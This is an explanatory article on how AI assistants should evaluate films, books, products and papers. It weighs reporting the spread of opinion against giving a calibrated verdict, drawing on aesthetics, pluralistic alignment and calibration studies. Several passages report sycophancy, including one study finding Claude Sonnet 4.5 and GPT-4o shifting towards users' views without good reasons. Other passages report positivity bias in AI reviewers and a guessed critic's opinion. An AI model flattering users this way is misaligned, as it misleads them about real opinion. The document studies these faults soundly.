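# Should AI assistants reproduce the real spread of critical opinion when asked to evaluate works?

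## What a request for an opinion on a work can mean

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude whether a novel is worth reading, which of two vacuum cleaners to buy, or whether a scientific paper is sound. These are requests to evaluate a work, a term that covers books, films, products and papers. People who evaluate the same work often disagree. The spread of opinion about a work is the share of a group that holds each view of it, for example the share giving it each star rating. An assistant can report that spread. It can also give a verdict, meaning a single overall judgment of how good the work is, or leave that judgment to the user. Which reply serves the user best depends first on what the user wanted to know.

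### Three questions in one

Someone who asks "Is it any good?" may want to know what people think of the work, how good it is, or whether they will like it themselves. These questions can easily have different answers. For example, someone may know that critics love a slow historical drama, accept that the critics are right, and still expect to be bored.

Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction in 1790. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), an empirical judgment describes the world and does not rest on the speaker's pleasure. A judgment of taste, such as "this is beautiful", does rest on pleasure, but the speaker claims to be correct and expects others to agree. Someone who makes a judgment of the agreeable makes no such claim. If one person enjoys Canary wine and another does not, neither is mistaken. What people think of a film is an empirical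 matter, which a good enough survey could settle. How good the film is calls for a judgment of taste, which on Kant's account no survey can settle because the majority can be wrong about beauty. Whether the user will like the film concerns the agreeable, although the assistant's answer is a prediction that can be checked once the user has seen it.

Not everyone accepts that the question of quality has its own answer, separate from what people think of a work or whether they will enjoy it. Cova and Pain (2012) gathered questionnaire evidence against the idea that people claim their judgments of beauty are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that questionnaire answers about correctness are a poor guide to how people judge in practice. If Cova and Pain are right, a verdict on a film is really either a report of opinion or a prediction of enjoyment. The question is clearer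 for products and papers, since whether a vacuum cleaner picks up dust or a proof holds is a matter of fact.

Even for products, though, average ratings can misrepresent quality. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025) argue that experienced buyers choose better products and also rate them more strictly, so the better of two products can get the lower average. An assistant that accurately reported both averages would then mislead a buyer who wanted to know which product was better.

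The question about what people think is also incomplete until someone names the reference population, the people whose opinions an evaluation is supposed to reflect. They might be professional critics, buyers, expert reviewers or even a single person. Schimkowitz (2026), in *Bill Simmons cuts ties with ChatGPT*, describes a podcaster who asked ChatGPT what the critic Roger Ebert would have made of *The Nice Guys* and got the answer "probably three and a half stars". Ebert had died before the film was made, so ChatGPT had no opinion of his to report and could only guess.

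The language models inside these assistants respond to such differences in wording. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) gave models pairs of films from a list of 200 and made them choose one from each pair. In some versions of the question, they asked which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste. In another, they asked which it would recommend to a general audience. The recommendation wording produced a different ranking of the films, so an assistant that misreads the question may well favour a different film.

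### Three ways to reply

It makes sense to speak of policies here because an assistant answers the same question for many people. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the reply that is best across all of them.

Reporting the spread of opinion directly answers the question of what people think. If the report includes people's reasons, it also helps users judge whether they would enjoy the work, since they can tell which camp they would probably join. It is less helpful on whether the work is good, because it gives evidence without drawing a conclusion. A verdict suits that question, provided that the question has an answer and the assistant is competent to find it. A verdict predicts enjoyment only where people's tastes are similar or the assistant knows the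 user's. Withholding a verdict, while describing the work and asking what the user enjoys, makes most sense when the user wants to know whether they would enjoy the work and the assistant knows nothing about them. It is hardest to defend when someone asks how critics received a film, because the assistant is then withholding a fact.

The companies' own rules offer some support for each of these policies. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes intended model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. That is close to reporting the spread, and it resembles some of the kinds of pluralism discussed in "The case for reporting the spread of opinion". OpenAI also tells the assistant to present an opinion as subjective rather than as uncertain, which assumes that it will sometimes give one.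 Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty, but it also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once. Both companies wrote these rules for conversation in general. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec that dealt mainly with other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

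OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How this ranking applies to a question about a film depends on what the question means. There is a right answer to what people think of the film and to whether this user will enjoy it, but people dispute whether there is one to how good the film is.

### An invented film

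A made-up case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a film, invented for this purpose, has received the following ratings from its viewers:

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewers | 30% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 35% |

The mean is 0.30 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.15 stars.

An assistant that reports the spread might answer, "Half of viewers gave it four or five stars, and four in ten gave it one or two." One that gives a verdict might answer, "It's a middling film, about three stars out of five." One that withholds a verdict might answer, "I'd rather not score it. It's long and has almost no dialogue. Do you usually enjoy films like that?"

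"About three stars" is a fair rounding of the film's mean rating, but only one viewer in ten gave it three stars, while 65 per cent gave it either one or five. On average, ratings were 1.55 stars away from three, where the maximum possible is two. If two viewers are chosen at random, there is a 21 per cent chance that one gave the film one star and the other gave it five. A user who hears "about three stars" will expect to find the film mildly pleasant, which is one of the least likely outcomes.

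The mean also does not help much with prediction. Suppose 1,000 people with the same tastes as these viewers ask whether they will like the film. Of these, 500 would give it four or five stars and 400 would give it one or two, so the same yes or no to everyone would be wrong for at least 400 people. Instead of following the mean, an assistant might judge the film on its merits and call it excellent, but it would then be answering the question about quality and should make that clear.

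Ratings with two peaks are common in real data. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang found them for 53 per cent of the Amazon products they studied in *Can online reviews reveal a product's true quality?* (2006), and warned that the average score of such a product may mislead buyers. But their data came from people who had chosen to post a review, so buyers as a whole may be less divided.

### Spread within a work and spread across works

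The invented film shows spread within a work, which is disagreement among people about the same work. Spread across works is how one evaluator's or one group's scores are distributed over many works. A critic who gives most films three stars and rarely gives one or five has a narrow spread across works, whatever other critics think of each film.

A model can match the average rating and miss how much viewers disagree. Suppose 85 per cent of viewers gave a second film three stars and 15 per cent gave it four. Its mean is also 3.15. A model that scores both films at 3.15 matches the human averages exactly but doesn't show that only the first film divides its audience. A model could also make the opposite error by reversing the first film's ratings, so that 35 per cent of viewers gave one star and 30 per cent gave five. It would then have the amount of disagreement exactly right but the balance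 of opinion wrong.

Most studies of AI evaluators measure only how scores compare across works, by averaging the human scores for each work and checking how close the model comes to that average. *Style over Substance?* (2026) did this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 against the average of the human reviewers, while a human reviewer compared with the same colleagues reached 0.835. The result is real, but this kind of test favours an evaluator that stays close to the middle. For the invented film, a machine that always answered 3.15 would match the average exactly even though no viewer held that opinion, while the typical viewer would miss the average by 1.55 stars.

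Overall agreement figures can also hide the works on which people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three existing benchmarks, one of them about summaries of computer code, by how much human raters agreed. For every criterion, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus. Disagreement also appears outside these benchmarks. In 48 studies of people reviewing manuscripts, compiled in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), average agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

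Some researchers do measure how much people disagree about a single item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tested models trained to predict how a group of people would rate a single text, including the share of ratings at each point on the scale. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was roughly 0.3 to 0.45, so the models could predict moderately well which texts would divide people. The section "How closeness to human opinion can be measured" covers ways to calculate the distance between two full sets of shares.

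### Training on text and on preferences

A language model learns in two main stages. In the first, developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers when its predictions are off. The text includes reviews, rankings and arguments about works, including, as Jee and Shaw point out, decades of film criticism. It therefore contains a good deal of human disagreement, though in the proportions in which people published it. In the second stage, people compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a separate program, a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This makes the model more useful, but it rewards answers that people like to receive, which may not represent what people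 think. Jee and Shaw note that such training tends to make replies to open questions hedged or evasive. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings of written answers followed average human ratings much less closely where the human raters disagreed. This may also be an effect of training, on the hypothesis that training relies mostly on examples where people agree.

### Bias, flattery, compression and calibration

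Several distinct faults can make an AI evaluation differ from human ones. Positivity bias is a tendency to rate or describe works more favourably than the reference population does. Sycophancy means changing an evaluation to please the person who asked for it. Score compression is the use of a narrower part of a rating scale than human raters use. Suppose that critics score a weak, a middling and a strong film out of ten, and that some invented assistants score the same films:

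| Scorer | Weak film | Middling film | Strong film | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 3 | 5 | 7 | |
| Assistant A | 5 | 7 | 9 | Positivity bias |
| Assistant B | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score compression |
| Assistant C | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | Both |
| Assistant D, asked by a stranger | 3 | 5 | 7 | None visible |
| Assistant D, asked by the director | 5 | 7 | 9 | Sycophancy |

Assistant A and the flattering version of Assistant D give identical scores, so distinguishing them requires a second request about the same film from a different person. Sycophancy can also lower scores, as when a user says a film is dreadful and the assistant adopts that view.

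Positivity bias can appear in the wording as well as in the numbers. In reviews of ICLR papers, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 44 of 192 by humans. A GPT model used them in 16 of 50, much nearer the human rate, so the size of the bias depends on the model.

Compressed scores can cluster at different parts of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which AI evaluators avoided extreme ratings and favoured the middle. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores clustered near the top, so compression and positivity bias occurred together. Positivity bias can also cause compression. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that AI reviewers overrated weaker papers more than stronger ones, which narrows the range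 of scores. A fair test of compression has to compare individual AI scores with individual human scores, because averages of several people's scores already cover a narrower range.

Calibration concerns confidence. A statement is calibrated when the confidence attached to it matches how often such statements turn out right: of all the films that an assistant gives a 70 per cent chance of pleasing a user, about 70 per cent should please. Checking this takes an outcome. For the ICLR papers, *Style over Substance?* used the conference's decisions, converting AI scores into probabilities of acceptance and calculating the Brier score:

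Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of papers, *pᵢ* is the predicted probability that paper *i* is accepted, and *oᵢ* is 1 if it was accepted and 0 if not. Lower values are better. All three AI reviewers did better than a forecast that gave every paper the same probability, so their scores carried information about the decisions. This does not show that the models' own confidence was calibrated, because the conversion had been fitted to past decisions.

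A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If a conference accepts three papers in ten, a forecaster who gives every paper a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the papers apart. Acceptance is also a committee's decision, and the committee may be wrong about a paper's quality. For a film, there is no such decision. An assistant can test its confidence about how viewers will rate the film, or whether a particular user will enjoy it, by waiting for the ratings or asking the user afterwards. But it can't test its confidence about how good the film is until someone decides what would count as being right.

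## The case for reporting the spread of opinion

An assistant can check a report of opinion against people's actual ratings, which it can't do with a verdict on quality. Disagreement is also a fact about the work, and often the one a user most needs. An average can hide it, as in the earlier example of a three-star film.

The same thing happens with real films. *Status and consensus* (Stroube and Waguespack, 2024) analysed 383 million viewer ratings of 4,012 films released in American cinemas between 1992 and 2018. Films with a male lead averaged 6.61 out of ten. Those with a female lead averaged 6.39, and viewers disagreed more about them. Among films with the same average, those with a female lead tended to have more ratings of eight or above. An assistant that reported only the average would hide these high ratings from a user who might well agree with them.

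### Would a single verdict narrow taste?

Readers put off a film by one newspaper critic can easily find another who liked it. If an assistant gave the same verdict to millions of people, many of them would hear no other opinion. Films it rated poorly would lose viewers, including some who would have loved them. Fewer people would then write about those films, leaving less praise available to later viewers and models. Reporting the spread would weaken this effect, because every user would learn that the film has admirers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give some general support for this worry in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, arguing that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

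Researchers dispute how uniform AI answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* argued that language models respond to open-ended requests in strikingly similar ways. It counted two answers as alike if their similarity score passed 0.8, and used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Even when such answers expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs passed the threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this objection does not explain all the similarity, and the reanalysis leaves open whether the "hivemind" is real. It also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

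A policy of giving one verdict would produce uniform verdicts by design, however varied the wording, so the argument about evaluations of works doesn't depend entirely on this dispute. It also requires evidence that people follow an assistant's verdicts closely enough to change what they watch and read, and similarity between answers doesn't show this.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues wrote about pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with differing values and perspectives. They distinguished three ways a model can be pluralistic, and each suggests a different kind of review. The invented film from the previous section, which is long and has almost no dialogue, can illustrate all three.

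Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic answer sets out every reasonable view. Sorensen and colleagues call a view reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. For the film, the assistant might say that admirers find the silence absorbing and detractors find it tedious. It need not say how many people hold each view.

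Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a specified perspective. A user might ask what a fan of slow cinema would think of the film. The podcaster who wanted Roger Ebert's opinion of *The Nice Guys* was asking for this kind of answer. Such answers suit users who know whose taste they share, but a broadly described perspective can easily become a stereotype. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that steering models towards each user's values could create personal echo chambers.

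Distributional pluralism concerns many answers taken together. For a question *x*, the model should give each response *y* as often as a reference population *G* does:

P_model(*y* | *x*) ≈ P_G(*y* | *x*)

If 1,000 people asked such a model to rate the film, about 300 would get a one-star rating and about 350 a five-star rating, in line with the viewers' own ratings.

A report of the spread is an Overton-pluralistic answer that also gives the share of critics who hold each view. It uses the same data as distributional pluralism, but puts the whole distribution into every answer.

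### Sampling an opinion and describing the spread

Take another invented film, which 70 per cent of viewers like and 30 per cent dislike. A model can sample from these opinions, so that 70 per cent of users hear praise and 30 per cent hear criticism. Or it can describe the proportions to every user. Suppose that 1,000 people with the same mix of tastes as the viewers ask about the film, and that the model knows nothing about them individually:

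| Policy | What the users hear | Users whose own reaction matches the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sample an opinion | 700 hear praise, 300 hear criticism | 580 |
| Always give the majority opinion | 1,000 hear praise | 700 |
| Describe the spread | 1,000 hear that 70 per cent liked it and 30 per cent did not | Depends on how well users know their own taste |

The first figure comes from 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. In general, if a share *p* of people like a work, a sampled opinion matches the user's reaction with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never higher than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Sampling therefore never predicts one person's reaction better than repeating the majority opinion does, and it usually does worse. Describing the spread of opinion leaves the prediction to users, who may do better than either policy if they also hear people's reasons.

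Sampling also misinforms people about opinion itself. The 300 users who hear criticism aren't told that most viewers liked the film, and the 700 who hear praise aren't told that anyone disliked it. A friend's opinion is a single draw too, but everyone knows that another friend might disagree. An assistant's answer, by contrast, looks like a considered assessment. If two people asked separately, there would be a 42 per cent chance that they got opposite answers, and neither would have reason to suspect that the other's answer was different.

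Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make a similar point about pluralism in general. Measures of pluralism usually cover a whole set of responses, while a user sees one response, shaped by what that user has just said. An assistant might praise the film to everyone who says they liked it and criticise it to everyone who says they didn't. Its answers would then match the spread of opinion its users expressed, although it had flattered each user and shown none of them any disagreement. In a small test on contested questions of value, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for the change. Neither model is current, but with any model, a match across many conversations doesn't show that any single conversation was honest about disagreement.

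Sampling is the right method for other tasks. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and trying out surveys. A studio that wants to know how an audience might react to a trailer could ask a model for 1,000 separate reactions, and it would learn little if they were all the same. The studio sees the whole set and knows that each reaction is one sample. Sampling can also counter the narrowing of taste when users want suggestions. If 1,000 people ask for a good novel, naming many different novels spreads readers more widely, and it misleads nobody so long as the assistant doesn't present its choice as the critics' favourite.

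Researchers disagree more about whether distributional pluralism should guide a general assistant than about these uses. In favour of it, Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity, and that developers who train models towards the average preference treat real differences between people as noise. But they accept that a proportional model will often voice a harmful opinion if that opinion is common. They also doubt that randomness is desirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which describes training models towards this goal, says the other two kinds of pluralism may be equally valuable in other settings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 argument that alignment should move from distributional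 to Overton pluralism. That move seems right for someone who wants to know about a film, provided the answer includes the share of critics who hold each view.

### Whose opinions to report

To report the spread of opinion clearly, an assistant must specify whose opinions it is reporting. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects. They argue that any claim of pluralism must state both what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments define success. Only 29 of the works specified both clearly enough, and had enough evidence from real people, to be included in the main comparison. Sorensen and colleagues had already asked who the target population should be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but did not propose an answer.

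The choice can change the answer a good deal. When a population divides into separate groups, the overall share is a weighted average of the shares within them:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w_g* P(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *w_g* is the weight of group *g*. In the data that Stroube and Waguespack split by gender, 308 million ratings came from men and 74 million from women, which gives men a weight of about 0.81. Suppose that 80 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men like a certain film. An assistant that used the ratings as they stand would report that 56 per cent of viewers liked it. If men and women counted equally, the figure would be 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, but for different populations, and a user who hears only "viewers" can't tell which one the assistant means. The people who post ratings may also differ from the audience in other ways, as the section on how far people agree explains.

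An overall figure can be right even when the figure for every group is wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one with 80 per cent support for an option and the other with 20 per cent. A model that swaps these figures still gets the correct overall figure of 50 per cent. If the groups were horror fans and everyone else, the assistant would report overall opinion of a horror film correctly but recommend it to the wrong people. Reporting each group separately avoids this, but figures for smaller groups are less reliable because they come from fewer raters. For most films, critics and general viewers are a sensible pair to start with, because both leave plenty of ratings and users often know which group they tend to agree with.

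### Popularity, prejudice and uninformed opinions

An obvious objection is that popularity is not merit. Defenders of crowd judgment often cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that applying the theorem to questions of value assumes there is an objective fact for the voters to get right. There may be no such fact about a film's beauty. Reviewers also read one another, so their judgments are rarely independent. And when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, as might happen with a difficult proof, adding voters makes the majority more likely to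 be wrong.

A supporter of reporting can accept this objection, because it applies only to an assistant that treats popularity as proof of quality. An assistant that says "Seven in ten viewers liked it" isn't claiming that the work is good. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the question of whether a model should represent average opinion or expert judgment, among other possibilities. An assistant that describes opinion can give both and let the user decide which matters more. But if someone asks whether a proof is correct, reporting opinions about it is a poor substitute for checking it.

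Crowds can also be prejudiced. Stroube and Waguespack found that both men and women gave lower ratings to films with female leads, and that the penalty was substantially larger among men. Because these films might have differed in other ways, the researchers also asked people to evaluate invented plots with a randomly chosen gender for the lead actor. The results were consistent with the real ratings. A model that sampled opinions would repeat this prejudice to some users as if it were the assistant's own view. Describing the spread would at least attribute the prejudice to the people who hold it, and separate figures for men and women would help users notice it. This would reduce the harm but not remove it, because a low figure may still put people off the film. A verdict learned from average ratings would also carry the prejudice, without showing where it came from.

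Other opinions are uninformed, such as a one-star rating from someone who gave up on a film after ten minutes. An assistant that reports opinion has to decide which views to mention. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule for political questions that depends only on how many people hold each position. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population has *n* people, it should represent any position shared by at least *n*/*k* of them. Applied to a film, the rule would require an answer with room for four views to include any opinion shared by at least a quarter of viewers.

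This rule protects large minorities but can leave out small ones with good reasons. If one reviewer in ten finds a fatal error in a paper, that reviewer's opinion is the most important. Ziems and colleagues worry more generally that methods which follow public opinion, or set limits on what counts as acceptable, may silence marginalised views. The usual scores may not reveal the omission. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that divides 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The prediction misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it leaves out the view of one person in ten. It therefore makes sense to include a view if many people hold it or if the reasons for it are strong, and to say which reason applies.

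### False balance

Presenting two sides can make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this with film reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

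The excerpts blurred the difference between the two kinds of film, even though everyone had the full counts. The effect was fairly small, and was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. Those participants' average estimate for the good films was 84.0, against 88.9 among people who saw only the counts. Their impression of how much critics agreed changed more, with an average rating of 2.53 against 3.63. A third group read two typical excerpts and gave an average rating of 4.48, so moderate quotations made critics seem more united than the counts alone did.

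Sorensen and colleagues suggest that stating how much support each view has may remedy false balance. Koehler's results show that this is only a partial remedy, though the film experiments had no group that read excerpts without counts, so they can't show how much the counts helped. An assistant that says "95 per cent of critics liked it" and then gives equal space to a rave and a pan may partly cancel the impression the figure gives. It would do better to give the minority's reason in a clause and devote most of the answer to what the majority thought.

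### Dodged questions and unreviewed works

Someone who asks whether a book is good may feel that a list of opinions dodges the question. Stray and colleagues tested reactions to similar answers, though about politics rather than books, by asking 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, responses that took a participant's own side scored about 0.75 on average, and balanced ones that gave a paragraph to each side scored nearly 0.7. The gap was much wider on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval of the balanced response was 26 percentage points lower. Participants rarely disliked balanced responses, but those who did complained more often of unclear writing and false "both-sides-ism".

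People may approve of a balanced answer without finding it useful, and they may tolerate one about abortion that would irritate them in a conversation about a thriller. Still, a report of the spread is less evasive than a bare list of opinions, because it commits the assistant to figures that could be wrong. It can also end with something the user can act on, such as "people who liked the director's earlier films mostly enjoyed this one". But if the user wants a judgment of quality, the report can't tell them which camp is right.

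The policy is least useful for new and obscure works. Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether any data on the frequency of responses exist. If a novel has four reviews, three of them favourable, the true share of favourable opinions among readers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent, even if the reviewers were a random sample of readers. An assistant should therefore say "three of the four reviews I found were favourable", without giving a percentage. It could instead predict how readers would divide and label the answer as a prediction, but models are only moderately good at telling which texts will divide people. For an unpublished manuscript that only its author has read, there is no opinion to report, so the assistant must either give its own judgement or decline to give one.

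## The case for giving one calibrated verdict

An assistant that gives a verdict goes beyond reporting what people think and judges the work itself. Anyone who wants assistants to do this must show that some opinions of a work are better than others, and name something an assistant could check its confidence against.

### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with John Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He was responding to the view that nobody should try to correct anyone else's taste. On that view, unlike opinions about matters of fact, feelings about a poem can't be wrong, because feelings don't represent anything in the poem. Hume thought this was plausible only for works of similar merit.

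Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two men tasted wine from a large cask. Both called it good, but one noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laughed at them until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong. Hume called this ability to notice fine differences "delicacy of taste." He thought a good judge also needed good sense, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is his standard of taste.

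The story supports less than it seems to, because the key confirmed that the men had tasted leather and iron, but not that the wine was good.

Because good judges are rare, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* takes the standard to be the agreement of qualified judges over time and across cultures, not the opinion of current critics. Hume's example is Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. For Hume, practice includes returning to the same work several times. An assistant that knows a film only from reviews does not meet this requirement. The acquaintance principle, discussed in "The case for withholding a verdict", would also disqualify it.

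Many critics have objected that Hume's account is circular because it identifies the best works as those that good judges admire, and good judges as the people who admire the best works. Hume answers that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate without first deciding which works are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this avoids the circle but may start a regress. Someone still has to decide whether a judge's responses are delicate enough and whether the judge has made the right comparisons, and those decisions are evaluations too.

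A developer choosing critics as a reference population could check some of Hume's marks of a good critic by counting how many novels each had reviewed and looking for ties to authors or publishers. Delicacy would be much harder to test. The standard for the assistant's verdicts would then be the judgment of a named panel, which is a more modest standard than good taste but one that other people can inspect.

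Hume also accepted that good judges sometimes differ because of their temperaments or the customs of their time and country, without any of them being at fault. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Scholars dispute how far Hume expected his judges to agree. If they differ, even a perfect record of their opinions would leave some works without a single verdict.

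### Disagreement without a mistake

Some philosophers think faultless disagreements are common. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines these as cases in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In one of its examples, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully about them, so each may hold the view she ought to hold. If so, an assistant that told Felicity that Matisse was better would be correcting someone who had made no error.

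*Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) asks whether the idea of faultless disagreement makes sense. Kölbel himself sets out a short proof that it doesn't. Olivia believes that Matisse is better, and Felicity believes that he isn't. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. If it is a mistake to believe something untrue, one of them has made a mistake either way.

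One could escape the proof by saying that Olivia believes only that she prefers Matisse, while Felicity believes only that she herself does not. These beliefs can both be true, but then the women don't disagree. Kölbel also objects that people distinguish a work's merit from their own preference. Someone who changes her mind after looking at the paintings again can say that her old belief about Matisse was false, even though she did prefer him at the time. Kölbel instead makes truth relative to a perspective. Believing something untrue from one's own perspective is then a mistake, and Olivia and Felicity can both avoid it. He doesn't think every dispute about taste is faultless, since people can misremember what they are judging.

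Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, argues that this kind of relativism permits too much. It makes someone whose taste ranks "Three Blind Mice" above Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as faultless as someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven. Baker draws on Hume for an alternative, in which a claim about a work's merit is true if every ideal critic with a view on it accepts it, false if every such critic accepts its negation, and neither if they are divided. Ideal critics may well be divided over Mozart and Beethoven, in which case neither side believes anything false. They would presumably agree that the Fifth is better than the nursery rhyme, which would make the opposite ranking false.

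Baker offers this as a workable theory and does not try to prove it true. It suggests a sensible policy for an assistant, giving firm verdicts where qualified critics agree and no overall verdict where they are divided. Real critics are not ideal, and one eccentric reviewer shouldn't block a verdict, so the assistant would need a looser threshold than unanimity, such as agreement among nine critics in ten.

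### What a verdict could be calibrated to

A claim such as "I'm 80 per cent sure that this novel is good" needs an outcome to be checked against. An assistant can supply one by predicting what experts will later agree on, whether a random reader will like the novel, or whether this user will. Here is an example of each for an invented, difficult novel:

| Target | Example sentence | What would prove it wrong |
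|---|---|---|
| Later consensus of experts | "There's a 75 per cent chance that most critics polled in ten years' time will call this a major novel." | Of many forecasts made with 75 per cent confidence, far more or far fewer than three-quarters come true |
| A random reader | "A randomly chosen reader would have a 30 per cent chance of liking it." | In a survey of randomly chosen readers, the share who like it is far from 30 per cent |
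| This user | "From what you've told me, there's an 80 per cent chance that you'll like it." | Of many predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, far more or far fewer than four-fifths come true |

All three sentences could be well calibrated at once, so "75 per cent" is useless unless the assistant says what it refers to.

A survey about this novel could refute the sentence about a random reader. With 400 readers, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, so a result of 40 per cent would be strong evidence against the assistant's figure of 30 per cent. The other two sentences each concern a single event, and one disappointed user doesn't refute an 80 per cent prediction, but a long record of such predictions can show that the assistant is miscalibrated. If 100 users received independent, calibrated predictions of 80 per cent, about 80 of them would like what they read,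 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. If only 65 did, the assistant would almost certainly be overconfident. Scoring rules, described in "How closeness to human opinion can be measured", extend this kind of check to predictions made with varying confidence.

The later consensus of experts is the closest of these targets to Hume's standard, and so to the question of whether the novel is good. But a prediction of that consensus takes years to check, and the result depends on who chooses the experts. An influential assistant could also help create the consensus it predicted.

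The chance that a random reader would like a novel is the share of readers who would like it. A verdict calibrated to that chance therefore reduces the spread of opinion to one number.

The most useful figure for a user deciding what to read is the chance that they will like the novel, and the assistant can check its estimate within weeks by asking them. But the assistant needs to know something about the user to make the estimate, and even accurate estimates are weak evidence of a novel's quality, since an assistant might become very good at predicting who will enjoy bad thrillers.

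### The averaging argument

An assistant may be better than a single critic at estimating what a group thinks. If people's ratings of a work vary around the group's average with standard deviation σ, one randomly chosen person's rating will typically miss that average by about σ. The mean of *n* randomly chosen people's ratings will typically miss it by only σ/√*n*, because their differences from the average partly cancel out.

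The ratings of the invented film with two peaks have a standard deviation of about 1.68 stars, so the mean of 25 viewers' ratings would typically miss the overall average by about 0.34 stars. A single viewer who gave the film three stars would be closer, but would be unlikely to do as well over hundreds of films. A language model learns from the writing of many reviewers, so its estimate may behave more like a mean than like one person's opinion. The advantage of averaging is greatest when ratings depend heavily on the rater, as they do for books according to the variance shares in "How far people agree about a work, and which record to trust".

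Averaging removes only the differences between people. If most reviewers share a prejudice, such as the penalty for female leads that Stroube and Waguespack found, the mean will contain it. The mean is also a weaker guide to one person's enjoyment. According to *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, how much people benefit from consulting a crowd about their own tastes depends partly on how diverse the crowd is and how similar its preferences are to theirs.

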